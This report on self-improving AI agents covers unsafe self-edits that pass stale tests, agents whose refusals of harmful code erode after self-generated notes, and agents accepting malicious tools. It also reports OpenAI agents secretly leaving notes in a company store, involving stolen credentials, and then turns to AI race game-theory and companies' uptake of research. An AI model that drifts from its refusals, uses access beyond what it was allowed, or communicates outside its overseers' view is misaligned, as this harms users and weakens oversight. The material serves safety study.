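Suppose an agent checks for permission before every protected action. A language model edits it to make it cheaper to run, and the new version stores the answer until the user's access token changes. The new version passes every test. Later, the service adds permissions that someone higher up can withdraw without changing the token. The new version then acts on permissions that have been withdrawn, while the original is still correct because it checks every time.

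The researchers created 72 histories of this kind with three editing models and introduced the new type of permission after four generations. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to leave permitted work undone, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

In a further experiment, the researchers combined the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring agents with the control program of another open-source system, and ran 48 histories. The archive stores each program's score from its first test. After the permission rules changed, unsafe programs kept their high scores, so the system went on choosing them, even though every affected archive also contained a correct program. The table shows how many of the 48 histories ended with an unsafe or a fully correct program after 60 edits. The new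 tests combined events in ways that the standard tests did not.

| Scores used | Unsafe, standard tests | Fully correct, standard tests | Unsafe, new tests | Fully correct, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores solved the problem on the standard tests and most of it on the new ones, but the researchers had to re-test the right program. In the 72 earlier histories, when they re-tested only the program that served as the basis for the next edit, 22 of the programs in use were still unsafe at the end. When they re-tested the programs in use, none were unsafe on the standard tests.

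Testing doesn't help if a program that fails stays in use. Some systems keep the current program when it and all its proposed replacements fail. In an analysis of 432 recorded choices, this rule kept a failed program 14 times. Falling back on the original program prevented all 14 cases.

The original was also a better starting point for repairs. The researchers took 42 programs that had become unsafe and had the models that produced them attempt repairs. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with one when they edited the original.

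Self-improvement still helped with these precautions in place. In a larger study, programs that were fully tested in every generation ended up fully correct and cost over 43 per cent less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. Programs that could return to an older version if it passed the current tests did about as well.

The researchers chose the rule changes themselves, and all 22 unsafe programs in the table came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in practice. A smaller experiment with Casbin, an open-source permission system, suggests the problem isn't limited to one model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was affected too. In that experiment, 12 of 24 histories ended with an unsafe program under old scores, and none did under current tests.

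For a company, the danger would come from moving a published method out of the laboratory. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on a fixed set of programming problems, where old scores stay valid, so its experiments could not have revealed this weakness. The rules of a live service change, so a company that copied the archive without adding new tests would copy the weakness too.

### Losing the ability to refuse

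Zhang and colleagues warn in their safety section that a self-improvement loop could amplify bad behaviour over successive generations if its tests measure only performance. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in other self-improving systems and called it "misevolution".

Their most striking result comes from a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote notes on strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of them without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful code requested.

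SWE-bench consists of ordinary bug reports, so the agent had not been practising anything harmful. Perhaps notes on how to finish a task make a model more willing to attempt any task it is given. The model's weights did not change, so deleting the notes should restore the refusals.

Changes to the weights are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves on problems they had created, and all became less safe. In one experiment, safety declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training, measured every ten steps. Several of these models were base models, which usually have little safety training to lose, so the finding may not apply fully to finished commercial products. But safety also declined in a system that started from a finished Llama model. Another agent, which had taught itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer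 avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords.

Agents that make or collect their own tools created and reused ones with possible security flaws in over 76 per cent of cases. When researchers offered them malicious tools from outside, the agents failed to recognise and reject them nearly 93 per cent of the time. These figures are high partly because the tests were designed to provoke failures. Without a comparison with human programmers, it is also hard to tell how much of the risk comes from self-improvement.

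The same caution applies to a test of agents that learn from customer feedback. The researchers wrote 40 short histories in which an action, such as giving a refund, had earned good ratings, and then presented a new case where that action was wrong. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action more than 60 per cent of the time. Because the histories were written by hand, the test shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

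However, the containers only protect the researchers' computers from the agent while it evolves. They don't show whether the finished agent is safe to use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated safety audit of their evolved agents, and the other three papers don't appear to report tests of whether their agents still refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads one of these agents can learn how well it fixes bugs, but not whether it became less safe as it evolved.

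Closing that gap would require repeating safety tests on each new version, which takes time and money. In the permission experiments, testing a program that ran only briefly could cost more than the program saved. A company in a hurry could skip those tests without visibly losing performance.

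## How could a publication make competing companies less careful?

A published method can affect a company even if its engineers never use it. It can help a rival catch up, which leaves the leading company less time for safety. It can also lower people's expectations of how much care is normal, so that a company faces fewer consequences for being careless. Game theorists have studied the effect of shorter leads in detail, and definite conclusions follow from their models' assumptions, but the models mostly leave out norms.

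### How a lead pays for safety

Much of the later work refers back to a very simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

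A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and in a disaster everyone gets 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. Armstrong and colleagues state the result for this case with little working, but the derivation is short:

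1. To win, the follower has to make up the gap by skipping precautions, so its safety must be below s − D, where s is the leader's safety.
2. If it wins this way, its payoff is just under s − D, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. It therefore stays out when s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.
5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

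This agrees with the formula in the paper. With e = 0.6 and D = 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. The follower could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, but it can also expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from staying out, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could get almost 0.3 by undercutting it and only 0.24 by staying out, so the follower would undercut it and the leader would lose.

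A published method that changes only capabilities affects this result only through D:

| Effect of the paper | Lead | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paper | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Helps only the follower, halving the lead | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Helps both equally | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Helps the leader more, adding half to the lead | 0.45 | 0.75 | 25% |

A paper can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which company benefits more from it. A company with a very long lead can lose some of it without cutting safety. For example, a leader that is 0.9 ahead could lose a third of its lead and still choose complete safety.

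Publication might also reduce enmity between the teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries for this purpose. If a release halved the lead but also halved enmity, e, to 0.3, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Enmity seems more likely to fall when rivals share their own work with each other than when a university publishes something both can read.

Free code might also bring in new competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 1, e is 0.6 and everyone knows everyone's capability, their formula gives an average risk of 48 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five. The risk rises because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. But a newcomer in the model is as likely to lead as any other team, whereas a small company with a downloaded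 scaffold is far less likely to lead than a frontier lab, so the real effect of a few more entrants should be much smaller.

Both companies in this model would do better if the leader chose complete safety and let the follower win. After the lead has halved, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.25 and the follower 0.10. If the leader stepped aside, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.85, and the payoffs would rise to about 0.34 for the leader and 0.85 for the follower. But once the follower raised its safety to that level, the leader could win with almost complete safety, and the undercutting would begin again. Stepping aside therefore works only if the follower believes the leader's promise to keep choosing complete safety.

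### What else openness changes

Bostrom's 2017 essay on openness draws on this model and suggests that a leading company might need its lead to finish a control method or to accept worse performance in exchange for safety. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a company with a comfortable lead could run the safe one while it looked for something better. This is harder still when more developers are near the front, since any one of them could go ahead without safeguards.

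Openness could also shorten the time available for safety research. Bostrom expects safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would speed up other AI work more than safety work. This could happen even if every company kept its safety effort the same.

However, he suggests that safety may benefit more than capability from outside scrutiny, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether your system is safe than about whether it works. For example, researchers studying self-improving agents ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code, which helped them find that old test scores can keep unsafe programs in use. They could not have run the code if Zhang and colleagues had kept it private.

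Bostrom also thinks the date of a release matters. If dangerous AI is still far off, anything published today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness does little harm. That was more reassuring in 2017 than it is in 2026, with OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher less than two years away. Still, scaffolds become outdated quickly as models improve. Papers published in 2025 on coding agents may have little effect on who leads in 2028, although the idea of searching over an agent's own code could stay useful longer than any particular agent.

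### What companies know about each other

A company can also use a paper's benchmark scores to estimate what a competitor could do with the same method. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table shows the average risk their formulas give for two teams with e = 0.6. A higher maximum capability means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

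| Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But a frontier lab can test its own models, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, while a team that also knows its rivals' capability takes them when the race is close. Either situation can be more dangerous, so the model does not show whether publishing scores is harmful.

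In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then do the same. The ability to respond this way matters a great deal.

### Races in which companies can slow down

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Each advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and this risk ends once both have stopped.

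If each company sees at once when the other stops, both develop their technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a company would stop even if it assumed its rival's technology would stay where it is. In one of the paper's examples, where the companies compete for market share, a company whose rival never got started stops after 1.9 units of development. Two equally advanced companies can continue to 3.5, where disasters arrive at nearly twice the rate. In this case too, a follower that catches up can make the frontier more dangerous, but it does so by keeping both companies developing for longer.

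The result also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company suspects the other is a type that will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until a disaster happens. With more trust, stopping and racing are both possible, and with a great deal of trust, endless racing becomes unlikely if both companies are actually willing to stop. A published method could do harm if it helped a third developer, whom nobody expected to stop, continue after the others had agreed to stop. The model has only two companies, so it gives no estimate of how much a third would matter.

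Faster news about whether a rival has stopped sometimes makes companies less likely to stop. In the paper's numerical example, each company thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If a company takes three periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both can agree to stop together. If it takes one period, neither will, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. If it takes half a period, stopping becomes possible again, because a company that goes first can count on a willing rival to follow quickly.

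In a second model, published two months later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can pause and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and disasters can happen only while the leading company's technology is ahead of that research. In the paper's "pacing strategy", the follower always races to catch up. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either safety research or the follower has caught up.

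A paper that helps the follower would cut this pause short. If the follower needs twelve months to catch up and a new method reduces that to six, the leader may lose half its waiting time. But the leader doesn't have to start racing then, because under the same strategy two companies that are level both pause, as long as they aren't too far ahead of safety research. Losing a lead therefore does less damage than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where any shrinking of the lead below D = e directly reduces safety.

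Whether the companies pace themselves depends mainly on the danger. They race when the risk is low, pace themselves when it is high, and could do either in between. For two companies that start level with safety research, pacing is worth more than racing if the disaster rate exceeds the profit growth they give up by slowing down. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. Slowing down to match safety research would cut profit growth to 10 per cent, so both are better off pacing if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster rate above 10 per cent a year. They may still race above that level if each expects the other to.

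Secrecy makes pacing harder in this second model because a company can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. The dangerous secrets are those inside the companies, and a university that publishes its method and results is not keeping such a secret. Its paper might make pacing a little easier if it helps outsiders judge what the companies can do internally.

### Starting recursive self-improvement

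The models so far treat AI progress as continuous. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, instead models two companies or countries that each decide once whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). Each gains 1 from starting, and each suffers an expected loss of r when either of them starts. If both start, the risks may add up, giving each an expected loss of 2r. They may also not add up at all. For instance, if RSI is certain to end in disaster or certain not to, a second attempt adds no danger. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

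| Loss from one start (r) | Risks add up | Risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 0.75 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

With r = 0.75 and risks that add up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each company does better by starting, whether or not its rival does, although both would prefer that neither started. A paper that only convinced a company that its rival was about to start would not change its decision, because it would start anyway.

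In the bottom right cell, a company's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to start. If the rival is going to start, the company faces the full risk whatever it does and may as well have the benefits, but otherwise it is better off holding back. Starting is worth 1 − r in either case, and holding back is worth −r multiplied by p, the chance that the rival starts. Starting is therefore better when p is greater than 1 − 1/r, which is one in three for r = 1.5. At that value of r, a striking demonstration of self-improving AI that raised a company's estimate of p from 25 to 40 per cent would make it switch from holding back to starting, even if it learned nothing from the method.

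This is the strongest argument for the worry that a publication can provoke companies to react without teaching them anything. It requires fairly unusual conditions, in which the danger is large, a second attempt adds little to it, and companies are close to the tipping point. Frontier labs already say publicly that they are pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI), so most of them probably put p well above one in three before they read any university paper.

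### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate perfectly, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave by having pairs of them play a race game. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

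The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60 per cent.

In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 80 per cent higher, other things being equal. There is weaker evidence that a player's position also mattered. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant, loses significance when the analysis leaves out how players behaved in the first round, and disappears when the player had just chosen Unsafe.

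Taken at face value, the effect of a company's position in the race gives less reason to worry about publication than the paper's title suggests. If a release helps the follower catch up, the leader should become less careful, but the follower should become more careful because it is no longer so far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the leader's safety matters because the leader always wins. In a real industry, companies behind the frontier can also cause harm, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

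The opponent's last move had a stronger effect, which fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. But these players were copying a direct rival, in a game where a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A university group isn't competing with OpenAI, and the experiment didn't test how players respond to a paper by someone outside the game.

### How norms could slip

Suppose a group releases a self-improving agent with only a container and a warning as safeguards. For this to make a company less careful, someone whose opinion matters to the company must notice the release, see it as normal practice, and expect less of the company as a result. The company must then respond by dropping a safeguard or deciding not to add one.

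A publication would most likely affect companies through researchers. Practices do pass from one paper to the next, as with the Mendel Gödel Machine's safety protocol, although that was a careful practice. Researchers could also bring their habits into companies. Bostrom describes the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread, and a student who has always run self-modifying agents overnight without approving each change may see nothing odd about doing so at work. Bostrom also notes that openness lets managers compare their own research with outside work. A manager who compared safeguards might conclude that the company's approval process was excessive. Neither point shows that any company has changed its rules this way.

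Recruits have real power over company policy. In Bostrom's account, the most capable young researchers gain the most from showing off their abilities, so companies that want to hire them have a reason to let them publish, whatever managers think of openness. Recruits who cared about safety could exert similar pressure, and there are signs of this in 2026. Conitzer describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The employees' statement on pacing AI development is another sign. At least the most outspoken employees are asking for more caution, so a careless university paper would have to counter their influence to make companies less careful.

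Investors might treat a release as proof that self-improvement works, and ask why a company that has spent so much doesn't have it yet. It seems a little far-fetched that they would also ask why the company's safety tests take months when a university used only a sandbox. Jeff Clune's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, describes its goal on its website as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Any company can call its goal safe, but the word suggests that this one expects investors or recruits to want at least the appearance of care.

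When an American court judges whether a company was negligent, it can treat what others in the industry do as evidence of reasonable care, but common practice doesn't decide the case. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't provide radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that pointed to university papers would have a weaker defence than the tug owners, since an agent that solves programming exercises in a container poses much less danger than the same method on a frontier lab's computers.

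Conitzer uses a story to show how sensible people could drift into a bad norm. Two neighbours share a house that may be highly flammable. Both like candles, and for years they have lit tiny ones without trouble. One day only very large candles are on sale. Neither neighbour would light one if they lived alone, but each expects the other to keep lighting candles as usual, and reasons that if the house is going to burn down anyway, they may as well enjoy the light. Conitzer suspects that something similar is happening in AI, where everyone is so used to pushing ahead that they expect others to do the same with recursive self-improvement.

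The safeguards in the published papers suit self-improving agents with limited capabilities. The danger would come from people keeping the same habits when an agent can retrain a frontier model. University papers could contribute to those habits, but so does everything else in the industry that has gone well so far with light precautions, including the companies' own products.

### Putting norms into the race model

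In the race models above, companies choose their behaviour based on payoffs and beliefs about their rivals, with no penalty for falling below an accepted safety standard. Such a penalty is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model, and adding it shows why norms might matter as much as the size of a company's lead.

Suppose customers, staff and courts will not tolerate any team whose safety is below 0.4. Without this norm, when D = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the follower keeps the leader's safety down to 0.5 by threatening to go just below 0.2. With the norm, the follower can't go below 0.4, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.7 and still win, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The norm reduces the risk mainly by restraining the follower, even though the follower loses the race.

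Now suppose a series of careless releases lowers the norm from 0.4 to 0.2. The leader's safety returns to 0.5 and the risk returns to 50 per cent, although nobody's capability has changed. Lowering the norm further would have no effect, because competition alone would then determine the leader's safety.

These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the mechanism. The two effects of publication can add up. If the same releases also halved the lead, the leader's safety would fall to 0.35, from 0.7 at the start. In this example, a strong norm also helps a leader that wants to be careful, so such a company has a reason to defend the norm in public.

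### Does safety only slow a company down?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a company down. Running an agent in a container and logging its changes takes hardly any time, though, so a company gains almost nothing by skipping these steps. In the model, such precautions set a minimum level of safety for every company. Competition would first threaten the measures that take more time, such as repeating safety tests on every new version, having people review changes, or delaying a release.

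Carelessness can also slow a company down. According to Clark in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI's agents discovered during training that they could leave notes for each other in a company file store. They left so many that the store went down. OpenAI had to withdraw stolen credentials, delete the messages and fix a security flaw. Clark works for Anthropic, a competitor, but his timeline follows OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Better isolation at the start would have saved the company time.

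This weakens the race models but doesn't refute them. A company that expects carelessness to slow it down will take more care out of self-interest, and customers may reward it. But the benefit of skipping a test is certain and immediate, while the harm from an incident is uncertain and may come after the race is over. Someone who believes the next few months will decide everything could still skip the test.

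### Is there only one winner?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, e represents the value of being first. If second place is nearly as good as first, e is small and even a short lead allows the leader to be completely safe. At e = 0.3, a lead of 0.3 is enough. A publication that halved that lead would still lower the leader's safety to 0.5, so reducing the value of being first removes that effect only if the lead is long enough to begin with.

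Grey and Segerie list several advantages of being first, including market share, the best staff and data, and a chance to set the industry's standards. None of these has to last forever. Calls to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, rest on the much stronger assumption that whoever controls AGI could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could do this. They point out that losing is much less frightening if the losers can't be dominated and may catch up in time. Their argument is mostly about countries, but the logic also applies to companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note a related view that spies could make any advantage short-lived.

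AI companies can put each other under pressure even if the race has no single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies earn profits throughout and can still take development further than either would like. How far they go depends on how much being ahead raises their profits. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, two companies that always split the market evenly stop after 1.0 unit of development, while companies that must compete for their shares can go on to 3.5.

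### Do companies react to papers?

In these models, companies respond to a rival's capability or to the news that a rival has stopped, and none of the models includes the effect of a publication. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a leader reacts as soon as its lead shrinks. In practice, a paper shrinks that lead only after a company behind the leader reads it, rebuilds the method and gains from it. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort even when nobody tries to stop it, so the originator usually keeps an advantage for a while.

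A leading company could react before all this happens, but only if it had reason to expect a large gain. A manager who read that the Darwin Gödel Machine still fell short of the best commercial agents might feel reassured.

Executives cite their competitors when they explain why they can't slow down. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement in which both sides slow down was very hard to get. Competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards under its own safety policy, likewise depend on a rival's releases, not a university's publications.

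In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between a company's internal progress and the moment rivals can see it. During that delay, a company has to guess what its rivals can do. A university paper is one of several clues, along with job advertisements, chip orders and departing employees. A rival's next product will usually show what it can do.

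## Do companies use the published methods, or are they already ahead?

Whether a paper on self-improving AI shortens the leader's lead depends on which companies use it and what they had already built. Companies rarely announce either, so outsiders have to look for signs that a company uses a published method and check whether that use began before or after publication.

### What would count as uptake

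| Trace | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The company's researchers know the work | Researchers cite many papers whose methods they never use |
| Reused code | Somebody at the company has run the method | The run may have been a one-off comparison |
| Hired author | The company employs someone who can rebuild the method | The author may be working on something else |
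| Product | The company trusts the method with customers | Its engineers may have had the same idea independently |
| Company's own statement | The company credits the paper | Companies rarely have a reason to make such a statement |

Citations are the easiest sign to find that a company used a published method, but also the weakest. Dates are useful mainly for ruling this out. If a company was already running its own version of a method when a paper appeared, it didn't learn the method from that paper.

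### The Darwin Gödel Machine at Meta

The clearest case of a company using a published method involves Meta. Zhang and colleagues built Hyperagents directly on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they cite, and kept its design of a growing archive of agents. Seven of the eight authors did the work at Meta, three of them as interns, and Meta hosts the code. One of the interns, Jenny Zhang, had also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

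It is harder to tell how far the method spread within Meta. Two of the researchers belong to FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, and one to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its main models, but that affiliation doesn't show that the division uses the method. The experiments all used benchmarks, with closed models whose weights the agents couldn't change. Meta also let the researchers publish everything, which a company would be unlikely to do with a method it saw as an important advantage over its rivals.

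Zhang already knew the method and brought it to Meta. Keeping the Darwin Gödel Machine's code private would have made little difference, because Zhang could have written it again. Publishing nothing might have made a difference, because a successful paper is one of the main ways a young researcher gets noticed. Publication may also have helped Jeff Clune, who worked on both systems and now has a well-funded start-up. A paper probably affects companies partly by drawing attention to its authors.

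### STaR and the reasoning models

The most important possible case of uptake is older. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that changes a model's weights:

1. The model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.
3. Where the answer was wrong, they tell the model the right one and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
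4. They train the model on everything they kept, then start again.

On a test of common sense, a model trained this way did about as well as one 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the commercial *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward), but gave few details and didn't credit STaR. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that an unnamed source saw similarities between the project and STaR. DeepSeek's published recipe for its R1 model also includes a step much like STaR's, in which the model trains on its own correct solutions. Two of STaR's four authors later worked at Elon Musk's company xAI, one as a co-founder.

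A link between STaR and o1 is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. Their resemblance is weak evidence because the basic idea, letting a system practise and training it on what worked, was common before 2022. In 2017, Google DeepMind's programs for Go and chess became better than any human by playing against themselves. OpenAI could have developed o1 from that earlier work without reading the STaR paper.

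Even if o1 does descend from STaR, it came out about two and a half years after the paper. That is slow if companies are rushing to match what universities publish. But reasoning models changed the whole industry, so if the link is real, one academic paper on self-improvement eventually had a very large effect.

### AlphaEvolve and its open copies

Companies also publish methods of their own. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the same month that the Darwin Gödel Machine paper appeared, and the two work similarly. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and a database keeps good versions to build on in later attempts. The main difference is that AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code.

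Google was already using AlphaEvolve on its own systems before announcing it. AlphaEvolve had produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which had been in use for over a year by the time of the announcement. According to Google, the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the software for training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

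The saving was only one per cent, but an AI model made it in the training of its own successors, inside a frontier lab. Zhang and colleagues left changes to training for future work. Google was therefore ahead of the university group in this respect before they published anything about the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Google described AlphaEvolve in a paper but did not release the program. Within weeks, an independent developer released OpenEvolve, an open-source copy. One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635 and OpenEvolve reached 2.634. In September 2025, Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system that needed only about 150 attempts to do as well on this problem.

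Outsiders therefore needed only a description to rebuild the method, which supports the view that keeping code private protects an idea only briefly. They couldn't copy Google's data centres or the training software for Gemini, which the method had improved. Academic researchers have also drawn on Google's work. In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues cite both AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that searched for programs in a similar way.

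### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside look at how far a frontier lab has got by itself. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

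The table shows how fast METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving compared with an earlier period. For the overall judgement, that period is March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
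| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing it | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |

The index is Anthropic's version of one that combines many benchmark results into a single score. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's restatement of the main result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

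An estimate of 1.1 times would mean Anthropic has hardly sped up, while 2.9 times would mean it has nearly tripled its pace. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may look worse than they were, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

An academic group that compares its results with Anthropic's public models is comparing them with something weaker than what the company has internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its model Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models' scores are included.

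METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added roughly 80 per cent of the old pace and everything else about 20 per cent. METR calls this highly uncertain but is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

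"Everything else" would include any ideas that Anthropic's staff took from recent papers, so if METR's figures are right, those papers can't directly explain much of the acceleration. They could matter indirectly, since the agents speeding Anthropic up may run on scaffolds that borrow from academic ones, and Anthropic's old pace may have depended on public research. METR asked whether progress had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI, not where Anthropic gets its ideas.

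The estimate is also about well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure. METR's staff disagreed about some of the conclusions. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life", and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

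Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Anthropic's published safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is reached when overall progress is, plausibly because of AI, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

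### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had relied on. The company said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public has to trust METR's judgement about this material, much of which METR says could be interpreted in more than one way.

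If Anthropic's explanation is honest, the company knows things about speeding up AI research that its rivals don't and that aren't in the public literature. That is the best available sign that a leading company is ahead of the papers. But companies keep many things confidential by habit, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, which is a good reason to be careful about forecasts. Nobody outside the company can tell how useful the redacted text would be to a competitor without seeing it.

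METR's independence was also limited. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

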